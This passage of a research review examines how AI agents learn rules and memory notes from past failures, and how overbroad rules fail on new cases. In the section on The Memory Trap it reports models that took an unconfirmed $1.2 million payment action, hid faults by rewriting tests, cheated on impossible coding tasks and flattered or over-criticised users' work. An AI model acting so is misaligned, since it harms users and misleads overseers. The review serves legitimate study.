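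Fu and colleagues ran a version of the seven-object swap test in which the same model answered the training questions and took the test. With Llama-3-8B, TextReg led TextGrad by 3.2 points, compared with 10.3 in the main experiment. With Phi-3.5-Mini, REVOLVE scored 90.9%, slightly above the plain prompt's 89.1% in the main experiment. REVOLVE's loss on this test therefore seems to have come from the change of model rather than the harder questions.

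The best evidence against case patches comes from switching off the filter that sorts the criticism. Without it, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 85.8% on the two three-object source tasks, and it also fell on the harder versions. This suggests that the criticism the filter normally discards lowers accuracy even on familiar kinds of question, though that criticism includes comments on style as well as case patches.

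All four models in the main tests date from 2024 and have about eight billion weights or fewer. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, TextReg still came first on the ordering and swap tests, but its lead over TextGrad was only 1.0 to 2.2 points. The main tests also used only single questions with one correct answer. In a preliminary experiment on CommonGen, where the model writes a sentence containing given words, GPT-4o accepted 87% of the sentences with the starting prompt, 83% with TextGrad's, 84% with REVOLVE's and 88% with TextReg's. Fu and colleagues leave agents and longer conversations to future work.

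### Corrections attached to examples

TextReg is designed to discard comments that concern only one failure. *No Need for Explanations* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of leaving such comments in the prompt.

Seven models received prompts containing eight worked mathematics problems. In one version, each problem came with only a correct answer. In another, it came with a wrong answer followed by a correct one. The longest version added a written correction between the two answers, explaining the mistake. One problem is to find the calories in a box of four bags, each holding 20 cookies of 20 calories. In the wrong answer, the calories in a bag are divided by four, and the correction explains that they should be multiplied by four.

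The models then solved new problems from four mathematics collections, repaired wrong answers and judged whether answers were correct. On one collection, they also judged individual steps. Pairs of wrong and right answers led to better results without the written corrections than with them in 88% of the combinations of model, collection and task. Without the corrections, the pairs also led to better results than correct answers alone in 85% of the combinations.

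On average, leaving out the corrections raised accuracy by 1.9 points when the models solved problems and by 2.2 points when they repaired answers. When they judged whole answers, it raised the F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, by 6.2 points. The size of the difference varied. On GSM8K, Command R+ solved 69.7% of problems after seeing only correct answers, 76.0% with wrong answers and corrections, and 79.9% with wrong answers but no corrections. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 91.8%, 92.8% and 93.3%. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier.

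Alazraki and colleagues suggest that the models overfitted to the corrections. They base this on explanations the models wrote for new wrong answers. Models that had seen written corrections wrote explanations averaging 373 characters, close to the examples' average of 423, while models that had seen only the pairs averaged 237. Explanations from the models that had seen corrections also shared more two-word sequences with the corrections in the prompt, with an average similarity of 0.152 against 0.093.

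This shows that the models imitated the corrections, but not that imitation made them worse at mathematics. Four experts rated 100 explanations from each kind of prompt on a scale from 0 to 2, and the two groups scored almost the same, 1.01 with corrections and 0.98 without. Some of the shared wording may be standard phrasing for pointing out an error. The experiment also did not measure a generalization gap, which would require scores on the eight example problems as well as the new ones.

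Another possible explanation is that the corrections made the prompt longer and more distracting. Alazraki and colleagues controlled for length only when testing whether wrong answers help. They added six more correct examples to the prompt without wrong answers, making it about as long as the prompt that paired wrong and right answers, but the pairs still did better in nearly every comparison. To separate the effect of the corrections' content from that of their length, they would have needed to replace the corrections with neutral text of the same length.

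The result is evidence against using explanations this way, but much weaker evidence against written rules. The correction in the cookie problem is about bags and boxes, and nobody asked a model to turn it into a general rule. The tested models were not learning from their own failures either, since the mistakes came from older, weaker models and the corrections from GPT-4. By contrast, *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes*, by Zhang and colleagues, gave the model general principles along with the original examples.

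Explanations attached to examples can also help in other settings. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, describe them as a way to make models more reliable on cases unlike the examples. *Can LLMs Learn From Mistakes?* (2024) reports that explanations of mistakes consistently helped when researchers used them to adjust the weights of open models.

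Even so, the pairs of wrong and right answers are a baseline for induced rules to beat. They take less work to produce, because no model has to diagnose the error or write a rule. A direct test would condense the eight corrections into a few general rules and compare those rules with the pairs on the same new problems.

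## Rules broader than their evidence

A model can avoid writing a case patch by removing the details of the failed case, but it may remove too many. Suppose an office assistant deletes a shared folder one evening without asking anyone, and a colleague loses work. A model that drops every detail might write "Always ask before acting." Following that rule would have prevented the deletion, but the assistant would also have to ask before opening a private file. An overbroad rule like this one also applies where its advice is wrong, as did the rule that moved every deadline to the end of the month.

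The failures themselves give no warning of this, for the following reason:

1. Each failure is a case in which the assistant should have behaved differently.
2. The failure set contains nothing else, so it has no cases in which the assistant should carry on as before.
3. A rule is too broad when it changes behaviour that was already right.
4. So nothing in the failure set counts against a rule for being too broad.

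More failures of the same kind don't help. "Always ask" would have prevented the loss of one shared folder or of a thousand.

The argument is weaker if the failure set contains opposite mistakes. For example, if someone has also complained that the assistant asked permission to open a private file, the rule "always ask" would repeat that mistake. Once a rule is in use, the errors it causes can enter the next failure set, but only after they have annoyed or harmed someone. Gao and colleagues gave their model a correct run on the same question, which is less useful here because it shows what the assistant should have done in that case, but not in which other cases the rule shouldn't apply.

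### Version spaces

Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described a way to keep track of the version space, which is the set of all rules in a chosen language that agree with the examples so far. Each new example removes the rules that conflict with it. A rule should apply to the positive examples and not to the negative ones. For a rule induced from a model's failures, the failures are the positive examples, and the negative examples are successes that the rule would spoil.

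The textbook *Machine Learning* illustrates the idea with rules that predict the days on which a person enjoys sport. Each rule gives each of six features of the day either a required value or a question mark, which matches any value. The most general rule has six question marks and matches every day, and the most specific rule matches none.

The office assistant's rules use only three features: the action, whether the file is shared or private, and the time of day. The instruction is always "ask first", and only the condition varies. For each feature, the condition can either require the value from the evening deletion or accept any value, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible conditions.

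| Examples so far | Conditions left | Broadest conditions left |
|---|---|---|
| Failure: deleted a shared folder, evening | 8 | Any action at all |
| The same, plus a failure: edited a shared file, morning | 2 | Any action at all |
| The first failure, plus a distant success: read a private file, morning | 7 | Any deletion; any action on shared files; any action in the evening |
| The first failure, plus a nearby success: deleted a private file, evening | 4 | Any action on shared files |
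| Both failures, plus the nearby success | 1 | Any action on shared files |

The nearby success differs from the failure in only one feature, so that feature must matter, which rules out half of the conditions. The distant success differs in all three features, so it rules out only "always ask". The additional failure rules out the narrow conditions but not the broadest one.

Real logs can mislabel failures as successes. For example, the assistant may have deleted a private file that its owner needed without anyone noticing. Counting this as a success would remove correct rules, and artint.info's *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* warns that a single misclassified example can make the whole method fail. The language of conditions can also be too limited. If the assistant may read shared files freely, the correct condition is "deleting or editing shared files", which this language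 cannot express.

Nobody can list every condition that a rule might state, but a developer can test one rule at a time by applying it to nearby cases that the assistant already handles well and checking whether any get worse. Someone still has to decide what counts as worse, because an unnecessary question may be acceptable if the rule also keeps a folder safe.

### Can prior knowledge supply the limits?

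The argument from one-sided evidence shows only that failures do not supply a rule's limits. A language model may supply them itself from its background knowledge of offices, in which case it would rarely write "always ask" in the first place. Every learner needs some assumptions. Without them, as artint.info explains, the most general hypothesis treats every case as positive unless it has already appeared as a negative example.

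This can work when the limits are common knowledge, as with the calendar, but not when they depend on a private fact, such as which folders a company has agreed to let its assistant delete. Even a model that has learned the limit may follow a rule that contradicts it.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of that risk. The models in the study wrote notes during ordinary, harmless interactions, not only after failures. The researchers also designed the later tasks to fall outside the notes' scope, by which they mean the situations where a note is justified. The results show what can go wrong, but not how often it does in everyday use.

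In each experiment, a model completed a scripted task and wrote a note to help the user in future sessions. The same model then received a different task in a new session, along with its note, a transcript of the earlier session, or no memory. The right behaviour was the same in all three conditions, so any extra errors came from the memory. The researchers tested five Claude models from Anthropic and, in less detail, OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

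A note can cause harm because it was written badly or because it was misread. Suppose that acting without asking is right only in situation c₀. A model that exactly follows the note "in c₀, act without asking" does no harm. If the note leaves out "in c₀", the same model does harm whenever the next situation x differs from c₀, which has probability P(x ≠ c₀). A transcript preserves the original situation, so any harm it causes comes from misreading.

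### Permission to skip a question

The autonomy experiments began with 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The later tasks were 200 simulated requests in which the model could discover a reason to consult the user, and 100 in which an optional check would reveal a problem. A model acting as judge rated the stakes on a ten-point scale, and the median rating was 2 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks.

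In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". It later received a request to apply settings that would send about $1.2 million in payments to an unverified account. It applied them without asking for confirmation in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten runs without it.

This result is evidence against the objection from prior knowledge. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in less than 1% of runs, so they could evidently recognise the danger. Their instructions also told them to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted.

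Whether the notes exceeded the permission is partly a matter of judgement. One user said "you don't need to keep asking me", which a reasonable person could take as permission for next time too. But this doesn't explain the results on tasks with an optional check, because a user who doesn't want questions hasn't told the model to skip checks it can run on its own. On the coding tasks with such a check, notes still raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions to 66%.

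### Ten repairs of the same kind

The coding experiments come closest to illustrating the argument from one-sided evidence. In each of ten sessions, the model found a correct, read-only program that failed an outdated test, and it rightly changed the test. All ten sessions were successes, but none contained a faulty program and a correct test, so nothing contradicted the rule "when they disagree, change the test".

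The researchers then reversed the situation in 50 cases. Each had a broken safeguard and a correct test that exposed the fault, and the right response was to keep the test and report the problem. In one case, a permission check gave unknown users administrator rights. With notes, the five Claude models hid this fault in 33 of 60 runs, usually by rewriting the test so that the faulty behavior passed. Without memory, they hid it in none of 15 runs.

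The table gives the results for both settings. Its rates of unsafe actions cover only everyday requests that called for consulting the user. With notes, the rates on coding requests were within nine points of those in the table.

| Model | Unsafe actions: no memory | Transcript | Note | Hidden faults: no memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 34% | 79% | 11% | 45% | 78% |
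| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 23% | 58% | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The figures for hidden faults come from only six notes per model. Opus 4.8's rate was 8% after five repair sessions, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen, so individual notes probably affect the rate a lot.

Liang and colleagues also used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so that a model can pass only by cheating. The test-repair notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% and Fable 5's from 18% to 19%. These rates count runs that reached the message limit as honest. Among finished runs, Fable 5's rate rose from 22% to 34%, so the one-point increase understates the notes' effect on it.

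### Kindness and rigour

In the last setting, some users asked for kindness after a painful event, and others complained that uncritical feedback had left errors in their work. The models later judged work that the user claimed to have written.

After a request for kindness, all five Claude models chose the weaker of two poems 26 to 35 points more often when the user claimed it as their own. The effect on mathematics was smaller. Opus 4.7 missed 22% of wrong solutions with the notes and 16% without them.

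After a complaint about soft feedback, four of the five models reported flaws in 46% to 65% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without memory. The test used only 40 sound arguments, and Sonnet 4.6 judged every response, including its own. Still, Fable 5 reported flaws in 54% of them, although it had limited the scope of its notes in most of the other tests. How well a model limits its notes in one area is evidently a poor predictor of how it will behave in another.

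More careful wording would solve only part of the problem. A judge rated 93% of 599 permission notes as broader than what the user had said, but notes rated as narrower still led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest ones. GPT-5.6 wrote a standing rule in only 15% of its permission notes, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, yet it still took more unsafe actions when it had notes. The transcripts, which kept all the context, also caused harm in several models.

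### Missing conditions, wrong causes and vague advice

Rules can fail on new cases for reasons other than a missing condition, and the remedies differ. Three rules that a model might write after the evening deletion show how to tell the faults apart:

| Fault | Rule | Deleting a private file, evening | Editing a shared file, morning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | Always ask before acting | Asks needlessly | Asks, as it should | Add "if the file is shared" |
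| Wrong cause | Ask before acting in the evening | Asks needlessly | Fails to ask | Diagnose the failure again |
| Vague advice | Be careful with files | No clear instruction | No clear instruction | Name an action or a check |

A rule that is too broad because it lacks a condition still prevents related failures, but a rule based on the wrong cause fails to prevent some of them. Vague advice, such as the earlier instruction to check dates carefully, often has no effect.

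In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar faults in five systems that give agents lessons from earlier runs. They collected 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved three times without memory. A language model acting as judge traced 70 failures to a wrong lesson and 41 to a sound lesson used outside its scope. In another 73, the agent misused a sound lesson or overlooked a better one. The judge found no link to memory in the remaining 171.

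In one simulated household task, the agent must look at an object under a lamp. It wrongly learned that the task ends once the lamp is on and the object is beside it. In one of the runs that led to this lesson, the lamp had been on for several turns with a pencil beside it, but the task ended only when the agent picked up the pencil. The agent applied another lesson, about answering people who ask for information by text message, outside its scope. When a contact asked it to place an order and request payment, it did both but then failed the task by sending him an unwanted confirmation.

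Vague advice can also do harm. In a simulated science laboratory, the lesson "interpret bulb behavior with caution" made an agent distrust a correct reading and look for circuit faults until time ran out.

### Keeping the evidence with the rule

A mistaken lesson is easier to catch if the agent can see where it came from. In WikiTrace, Lee and colleagues' system, each lesson includes what to do, when it applies and when it does not. It also links to a summary of the original run and to the complete record. The agent starts with all the lessons and can open the records when a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another.

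The researchers measured benefit and damage separately. Gain is the rate at which an agent with memory solves tasks it usually fails without memory, and regression is the rate at which it fails tasks it usually solves without memory. They compared WikiTrace with a version that had the same lessons but no links to the evidence and no instruction to consult it. Both versions used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight groups of tasks.

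| | No memory | Lessons only | Lessons with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 79.5 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| Regression | 9.7% (rerun) | 6.5% | 4.5% |

Regression was highest without memory because agents sometimes fail tasks they usually solve. Neither version therefore caused a net loss on tasks the agent could already do. The judge attributed 26 failures to wrong or out-of-scope lessons in the version without evidence and 13 in WikiTrace.

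Both versions had the stated conditions, so the comparison does not show whether those conditions helped. Not all of the improvement came from reading the evidence, because in the text-based games WikiTrace also outscored the other version in runs where the agent never opened a record. Agents in those runs reported using fewer lessons, so the instruction to check may have made them more selective.

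Lessons from failures were both useful and risky. In the two games studied, lessons from failed runs led to better scores than lessons from successful ones. Combining the two did best, though it also drew on more runs. Failure lessons alone led to regression rates of 9.3% in a crafting game and 9.4% in the science laboratory without the evidence, and 7.1% and 8.9% with it.

Access to the evidence does not fully protect models, because the transcripts in *The Memory Trap* were evidence and still misled some of them. But the transcripts usually did less harm than the notes, especially in the test-repair experiments. Liang and colleagues did not try giving a model both the transcripts and the notes.

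### Treating a rule as a hypothesis

Another approach is to use later results to decide how far to trust a rule. In *Memory as Belief*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) represent a memory's usefulness as an uncertain probability, described by a Beta distribution with parameters α for favourable evidence and β for unfavourable evidence. The distribution has mean α / (α + β) and narrows as evidence accumulates.

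With no evidence, both parameters are 1. If the evidence were a simple count, one success in one trial would give α = 2 and β = 1, with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.24. Ninety-seven successes in 100 trials would give α = 98 and β = 4, with a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Ranking by plain success rate would put the single success higher, at 100% against 97%.

Xu and colleagues train a small language model to predict α and β from the current task and a memory together, instead of keeping a separate count for each memory. The same advice can then be credible for one task and doubtful for another. Their example is a recursive search method that works on small problems and runs out of space on large ones. In effect, the small model can learn a condition that the written rule lacks.

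The system chooses memories by combining their similarity to the task with a random draw from each memory's distribution, so it sometimes picks memories that have rarely been tried. Afterwards, the agent repeats the task with one memory left out at a time. A memory gets credit if the agent succeeds with all the memories but fails without that one, and blame if the agent fails with all of them but succeeds without it.

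Comparing one run with a memory to one run without it is unreliable. If an agent solves a task 70% of the time with or without the memory, the memory will appear to help in 21% of comparisons and to hurt in another 21%. These errors cancel out only over many tasks.

The system averaged 53.4% on five collections of questions and programming tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 48.2% without memory and 49.5% for the best rival. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 54.6%, 48.6% and 52.1%. Part of the lead may come from extra computation, because the system makes three attempts and a judge picks one. On two of the collections, however, three rivals with the same number of attempts and the same judge scored lower. Accuracy also fell on all three collections where the researchers tried choosing memories by similarity alone.

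These averages do not show how many correct answers the memories turned into wrong ones. The memories came from successes as well as failures. When every attempt at a task had failed, the instructions let the model write only a warning or a check, not positive advice. This restriction is sensible when the evidence is one-sided, but Xu and colleagues did not test its effect separately.

Learning from outcomes also has a drawback that questions with an answer key don't reveal. The system discovers that a rule is too broad only after applying it in the wrong place and failing. For the $1.2 million payment, that discovery would come too late. Liang and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask the user before treating a remembered preference as permission for an irreversible action, though they have not tested this.

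## How the level of abstraction affects transfer

A rule can fail on new cases because it keeps too many or too few details of the failed case, which suggests that an intermediate level of abstraction works best. Studies comparing rules that stay close to the original cases with more general ones have had conflicting results, partly because most of them change several properties of a rule at once.

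### Breadth, wording and length

A rule's breadth is the range of cases it covers. Its abstractness is how much its wording describes a general procedure or value rather than particular details, and its length is the number of tokens in it. In the table, each of the last three rules differs from the first mainly in one of these properties.

| Rule | Applies to | Wording | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
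| Write every date like 2027-02-28 | Every date | Concrete | Short |
| Write every leap day like 2028-02-29 | One day every four years | Concrete | Short |
| Write every date in a clear form | Every date | Abstract | Short |
| Write every date with four digits for the year, a hyphen, two digits for the month, another hyphen and two digits for the day | Every date | Concrete | Long |

Condensing a long list into a few general rules usually makes the rules cover more cases, gives the model more freedom in interpreting them, and leaves it less to read. If accuracy then rises, any of these changes could be the cause. The same ambiguity applies to TextReg, which favours rules that are both short and broad.

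### LEAP: the same mistakes at two levels

LEAP, the method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, produces two lists of rules from one set of mistakes:

1. A model answers a few questions with known answers, usually three, without seeing any worked examples. It answers each one 15 times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. A program keeps the wrong answers.
3. For each wrong answer, the model sees the correct solution, explains the mistake and writes a low-level rule.
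4. The model condenses all of these into about five high-level rules, which should not depend on any particular example.

All the rules come from the model's own failures on very few questions. A typical run produces about 30 low-level rules from three questions.

The model then answers unseen questions from the same collection, with the worked examples and one of the two lists of rules in its prompt. The baseline prompt has the worked examples but no rules. The table gives the results for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts about several subjects, and DROP, whose questions require arithmetic or logic about a passage.

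| Accuracy (%) | No rules | Low-level rules | High-level rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5-turbo | 29.10 | 32.60 | 30.35 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4 | 36.35 | 39.30 | 39.65 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4-turbo | 38.10 | 37.85 | 38.75 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini Pro | 28.25 | 23.70 | 25.50 |
| DROP, GPT-3.5-turbo | 63.20 | 63.35 | 63.00 |
| DROP, GPT-4 | 72.05 | 79.55 | 78.60 |
| DROP, GPT-4-turbo | 83.40 | 83.60 | 80.00 |
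| DROP, Gemini Pro | 64.60 | 67.15 | 67.60 |

The low-level rules did better in four of the eight rows, and the high-level rules did better in the other four. On two collections of mathematics problems, neither list of rules changed any model's accuracy by more than 1.6 points. Average accuracy over all 16 combinations of model and collection was 58.8% without rules, 59.5% with the low-level rules and 59.4% with the high-level ones. Most of the gain came from GPT-4 on DROP. Without that combination, each list raised average accuracy by only about 0.2 points.

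Condensing the rules lowered GPT-4-turbo's score on DROP by 3.6 points. This difference is too large to attribute to the choice of the 2,000 test questions. But Zhang and colleagues generated the rules only once for each model and dataset, so a second set of rules might have given a different result.

On HotpotQA, Gemini Pro did worse with the low-level rules than with no rules, and condensing them recovered less than half of the loss. Zhang and colleagues considered the low-level rules correct and useful, but also wordy, similar to one another and too focused on the examples behind them. They believe these faults kept both the low-level and the condensed rules from generalizing, but they did not test this explanation, for example by removing the repetition and rerunning the test.

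The rules hurt Gemini Pro much more when it had no worked examples. Its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 19.75% to 3.30% with the low-level rules and to 2.45% with the high-level ones. Under the same conditions, GPT-4 improved from 27.80% to 31.20% with the low-level rules and to 30.90% with the high-level ones.

### Where LEAP helped and where it didn't

Zhang and colleagues also tested three models on the 27 tasks of Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. For 14 tasks that they selected because the differences were most meaningful, they report that at least one of the two lists beat the baseline in 37 of 42 combinations of model and task. On the other 13 tasks, at least one list beat the baseline in only 10 of 39 combinations, and both fell below it in 17. These counts also favor the rules, because a combination counts as a success if either list beats the baseline.

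Condensing low-level rules into high-level ones could help or hurt, even with the same model. In a task about humorous changes to names, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 60.1% without rules, 53.5% with the low-level rules and 68.1% with the high-level ones. In a task about sport, it scored 93.9%, 94.8% and 88.0%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that predicted which level would score higher.

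One reason may be that the two levels differ in when the model writes the rules, but not reliably in how the rules are worded. For example, a low-level rule for counting objects only advised keeping the response relevant, so it was already abstract before any condensing. With this rule in its prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo correctly left four stoves and two lamps out of a count of musical instruments.

Some high-level rules had little to do with the task. GPT-4's list for evaluating logical expressions began with advice to be clear and concise, avoid redundancy and make each response unique. GPT-4's accuracy still rose from 96.8% to 97.6%, but that is only two more correct answers out of 250, which is weak evidence that the content of the rules helped.

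Open models did not benefit from writing rules. Zhang and colleagues report that these models wrote useful rules but did not follow them when answering new questions. Llama-2-chat-70B solved 52.5% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems without rules, 50.6% with its own low-level rules and 47.0% with its own high-level rules. To separate writing rules from following them, the researchers then gave Llama rules written by GPT-4. It solved 49.8% with the low-level rules and 51.0% with the high-level ones, both below its score without rules.

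This result suggests that a better rule can be useless to a model that cannot apply it. But the researchers only assumed that GPT-4's rules were good, and a longer prompt may simply have distracted Llama. The result also applies only to models of that period, because newer open models have gained from written lessons.

### Insights from other kinds of programming

LEAP took its test questions from the same collections as the mistakes. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested more distant transfer by giving coding agents memories only from other kinds of programming work. For example, an agent repairing a large software project could read notes from short programming contests but not from other repairs.

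GPT-5-mini was run as an agent on six collections of tasks, and each run was stored as a memory in four formats. A trajectory lists the agent's commands and their results, and a workflow keeps only the reusable commands. A summary describes the run and explains its outcome, while an insight gives general advice without file names or similar details. For each new task, the agent received three memories in one format, chosen by their similarity to the task or to the agent's plan for it.

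| Success rate (%) | No memory | Trajectory | Workflow | Summary | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success in three attempts | 52.3 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 56.0 |
| Average attempt | 43.5 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.1 | 45.4 |

Success rates rise with abstraction in both rows. But the formats also differ in length and content, since summaries and insights include an explanation that trajectories lack. Insights led summaries by only 0.3 points on the average attempt. Insights raised the share of tasks solved at least once by 2.6 points with DeepSeek V3.2 and 1.8 points with Qwen3-Coder, both open models.

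Kim and colleagues next compared insights only with other insights, to keep the format constant. They had a model guess the original task from each insight and measured how close the guess was. They classified the 30% of insights with the closest guesses as task-specific and the 30% with the least accurate guesses as task-agnostic.

| Average attempt (%) | Programming contests | Software repair | Replicating research | Mean |
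|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 86.3 | 62.3 | 5.9 | 51.5 |
| Task-specific insights | 88.7 | 61.7 | 6.7 | 52.3 |
| Task-agnostic insights | 89.3 | 62.7 | 8.2 | 53.4 |
| All insights | 87.7 | 63.3 | 11.9 | 54.3 |

The task-agnostic insights scored 1.1 points higher than the specific ones, which is about nine more successful runs out of 870 if each task had three runs. Kim and colleagues give no confidence interval. A rough calculation that treats the runs as independent gives a 95% range from about 4 points in favour of the specific insights to about 6 points in favour of the agnostic ones. A task-by-task comparison could narrow this range. The researchers call the result evidence that abstraction is a key factor, but it is also compatible with no difference.

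The comparison also covers only a small range of abstraction, because even the task-specific insights were written under instructions to leave out details. The full collection of insights did better than either part, possibly because a larger collection contains more relevant advice. In a separate experiment, success rose with the size of the collection.

How broadly an insight applies should be judged separately from how concretely it is worded. One useful insight from a programming contest recommended a particular way to run a small test from the command line, and an agent later used it while repairing Django, a framework for building websites. Its wording is fairly concrete, but the technique is useful in many programming tasks. When GPT-5 classified the reasons for successful transfer, specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5%. Most of the benefit came from working habits, such as inspecting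 code before editing it and testing it afterwards.

General advice could also be misread. One insight was to check that all the necessary files exist before starting an expensive experiment. An agent that had to train a program to navigate a maze used this advice to justify a short trial run instead of proper training, and failed the task.

These memories came from both successes and failures, as judged by a model, and the researchers wrote separate instructions for each. They did not report separate results for the two kinds, so the experiment cannot show how abstraction affects rules that come only from failures.

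### Skills from whole tasks and from subtasks

A rule can also apply to more tasks if it covers a smaller part of each one. The steps for logging in to an online shop are useful for many orders, while few people need instructions for ordering every weightlifting bench in their shopping cart.

Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Break It Down, Pass It On* with skills, meaning reusable procedures that an agent writes from its own runs. They used 11 models and 809 tasks involving simulated apps, office documents and data analysis. One agent handled each task as a whole and wrote one skill at the end. Another divided the task into subtasks and wrote a skill after each one. Both agents followed the same instructions for writing skills, wrote them as either text or Python code, and retrieved up to five at a time.

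| Average success (%) | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with whole-task skills | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| Agent with subtask skills | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 |

Because the two agents work differently, each is best compared with the same agent without skills. Whole-task skills lowered success by 1.2 points as text and 4.1 points as code, while subtask skills raised it by 1.9 points as text and 0.5 points as code. The 95% intervals are about two points either side of each average, so the smaller changes are uncertain. When Feng and colleagues reran four of the models with the tasks in a different order, all four effects kept the same direction.

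They also gave subtask skills to the agent that normally used whole-task skills. With two of the models, its success rate was 9.9 points higher on average than with its own skills, although it retrieved about as many skills per task. Its success rate on the simulated apps was 12.4 points higher than with no skills, but on the other two collections it only returned to about its level without skills. Much of the difference therefore comes from the skills themselves, not just from the agent's habit of dividing up its work.

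The shopping example shows how whole-task skills can become patches for a single case. The code skill from the whole task kept the product from the original request as its default search term. The subtask skills covered logging in, filtering the cart and placing an order, without naming a product.

Whole-task code could also keep an agent from working through the new task. On the simulated apps, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded in 27.3% of tasks without skills and 1.0% with whole-task code. It stopped within two steps in 69% of the tasks with this code, because it called the stored function once and treated the task as finished. Only 0.2% of its runs with code from subtasks ended that early.

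Between 75% and 83% of the skills came from tasks that the agent had failed to solve, but most were not corrections of a mistake. The agents wrote skills after every run, whatever the outcome, and nobody asked them for a rule that would have prevented the failure. A failed task may also have included subtasks that went well.

### Measuring specificity and abstractness

Feng and colleagues explain their results with two measures based on how similar a skill's description is to the descriptions of the tasks. A skill's specificity depends on the task it resembles most:

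specificity = probability that this similarity is at least as high as that between two random tasks

Its abstractness depends on how evenly its relevance is spread. Each similarity is divided by 0.1, and a standard function called softmax converts the results into shares that add up to 1. If H is the entropy of these shares and N is the number of tasks, then:

abstractness = exp(H) / N

The term exp(H) is the effective number of tasks to which the skill is relevant. The researchers multiply the two measures to get the skill's utility. The table shows this calculation for three invented skills and four tasks, with assumed values for specificity.

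| Skill | Similarity to the four tasks | Specificity | Abstractness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to one task | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Relevant to all | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Irrelevant to all | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The irrelevant skill gets the maximum abstractness score because it is equally irrelevant to every task, so the other measure is necessary. Abstractness here measures breadth rather than wording, so a concretely worded skill for logging in could score highly if most tasks require a login. Neither measure reflects whether the procedure is correct.

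For the agent that divided up its work, success rose from 22.8% on the tasks with the lowest-utility skills to 31.0% on those with the highest. When the researchers grouped tasks by specificity or abstractness alone, success rose and then fell, which fits the idea that an intermediate level works best.

A more direct test split each collection of skills at its median utility and gave an agent only the upper or lower half. The agent scored higher with the more useful half in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 5.2 points overall and by at most 2.5 points for subtask skills. Utility therefore seems informative, but its effect may be small, since the 95% intervals overlapped in five of the six comparisons.

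### One general principle or many detailed ones

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested a much larger difference in abstraction, comparing detailed principles with variations on "do what's best for humanity". People wrote all the principles, so the experiment is relevant to how abstraction affects rules, but not to whether a model can write good rules from its failures.

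The detailed constitution had four principles for each of five traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation. The general one had nine principles about the good of humanity. For each question, a model chose the better of two answers according to a randomly picked principle. These choices were then used to train a preference model, which scores answers. In the cleanest comparison, both constitutions were applied to the same questions and answers, so only the principles differed.

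On nine tests closely related to the five traits, the detailed principles led to slightly better results with the largest model (175 billion weights). The general principles worked nearly as well for several traits but poorly for claims to a personal identity, where the model preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity.

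The order reversed on more conventional kinds of harm, which the detailed principles did not address, and the preference models trained with general principles did better. In this case, the advantage of detailed rules was limited to situations close to the ones they describe.

For detecting the traits, the general principles appeared to work only at 175 billion weights. The smaller preference models learned from choices that a model with 175 billion weights had already made, so the experiment shows that they struggled to learn the pattern in those choices. It doesn't show that they misread the principles, and therefore isn't quite evidence that a model must be capable enough to apply a general rule.

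When Kundu and colleagues used the general principles to train an assistant without examples of helpful behaviour, it became evasive after about 250 training steps and told users to consult human experts. Adding human judgements of helpfulness prevented this. The researchers also warn that the model must interpret such a broad principle itself, and that its interpretation will probably vary with language and culture.

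### Why the results differ

Kim and colleagues argue mathematically that more abstract memories always transfer better. They divide a memory into a general part, which makes up a share A of the whole, and a part specific to its source. If the memory has a fixed capacity, raising A replaces specific details with general knowledge. They assume that these details are only noise on a new task, so replacing them always helps. This assumption is plausible for an agent moving from programming contests to software repair, but less so for one answering more questions of the same kind.

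A simple formula shows what happens without this assumption. Suppose that the general part would add g points of accuracy if the model always applied it correctly, and that the model does so in a fraction a of cases. The details add s points, which can be negative. Then:

gain = A × a × g + (1 − A) × s

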